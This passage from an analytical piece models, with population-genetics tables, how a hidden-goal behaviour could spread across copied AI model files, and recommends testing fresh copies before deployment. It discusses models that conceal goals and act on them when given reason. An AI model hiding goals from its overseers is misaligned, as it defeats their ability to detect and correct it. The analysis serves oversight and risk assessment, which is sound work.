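| Generations from one file to half | Never reaches half | 96 | 21 |
| Total time | Stays near 0.01% of files | 14 years | About 3 weeks |

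The high case is almost as fast as the filter allows. Going from one in 1,000 to dominance takes about 10 bits, and at r = 0.71 the filter can provide at most 0.49 bits per generation, so the minimum is about 20 generations.

The range from three weeks to never is too wide to be useful by itself. Changing one input at a time, with the others held at their middle values, shows which inputs make it so wide.

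| Input changed | Time to half with the low value | Time to half with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Selection coefficient, s | Never; averages about 1% of files | 3.1 years |
| Copying fidelity, f | Never; averages about 0.9% of files | 12 years |
| Effective population size, N_e | 99 years | 3.2 years |
| Chance of gaining the line anew, μ | 126 years | 3.1 years |
| Length of a generation | 185 years | 2.0 years |

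In the middle case, the line does not reach half of all files within five years. It does if s, N_e or μ is high, or if the generation is short. Only changing s can take the result from never reaching half to reaching it in under five years. With f at 0.98, the line can grow only if s exceeds about 0.02. The earlier illustrative penalty for hiding a goal, an s of −0.015, would keep the line rare whatever the other inputs.

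The conclusion changes even more if the model can't already produce the behaviour. With N_e at 1,000 and weekly copying, amplifying an existing behaviour takes 3.2 years. If selection has to assemble the behaviour from three parts, the earlier valley calculation gives about 250 years when the intermediates are neutral and 480,000 years when each reduces fitness by 5%. Those figures also assume near-perfect copying, which makes assembly easier.

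A company should therefore first test whether a fresh copy of its model ever shows the behaviour. By the earlier 3/n rule, ruling out the middle value of μ would require 30,000 runs without the behaviour, in situations where a model with a hidden goal would have a reason to act on that goal.
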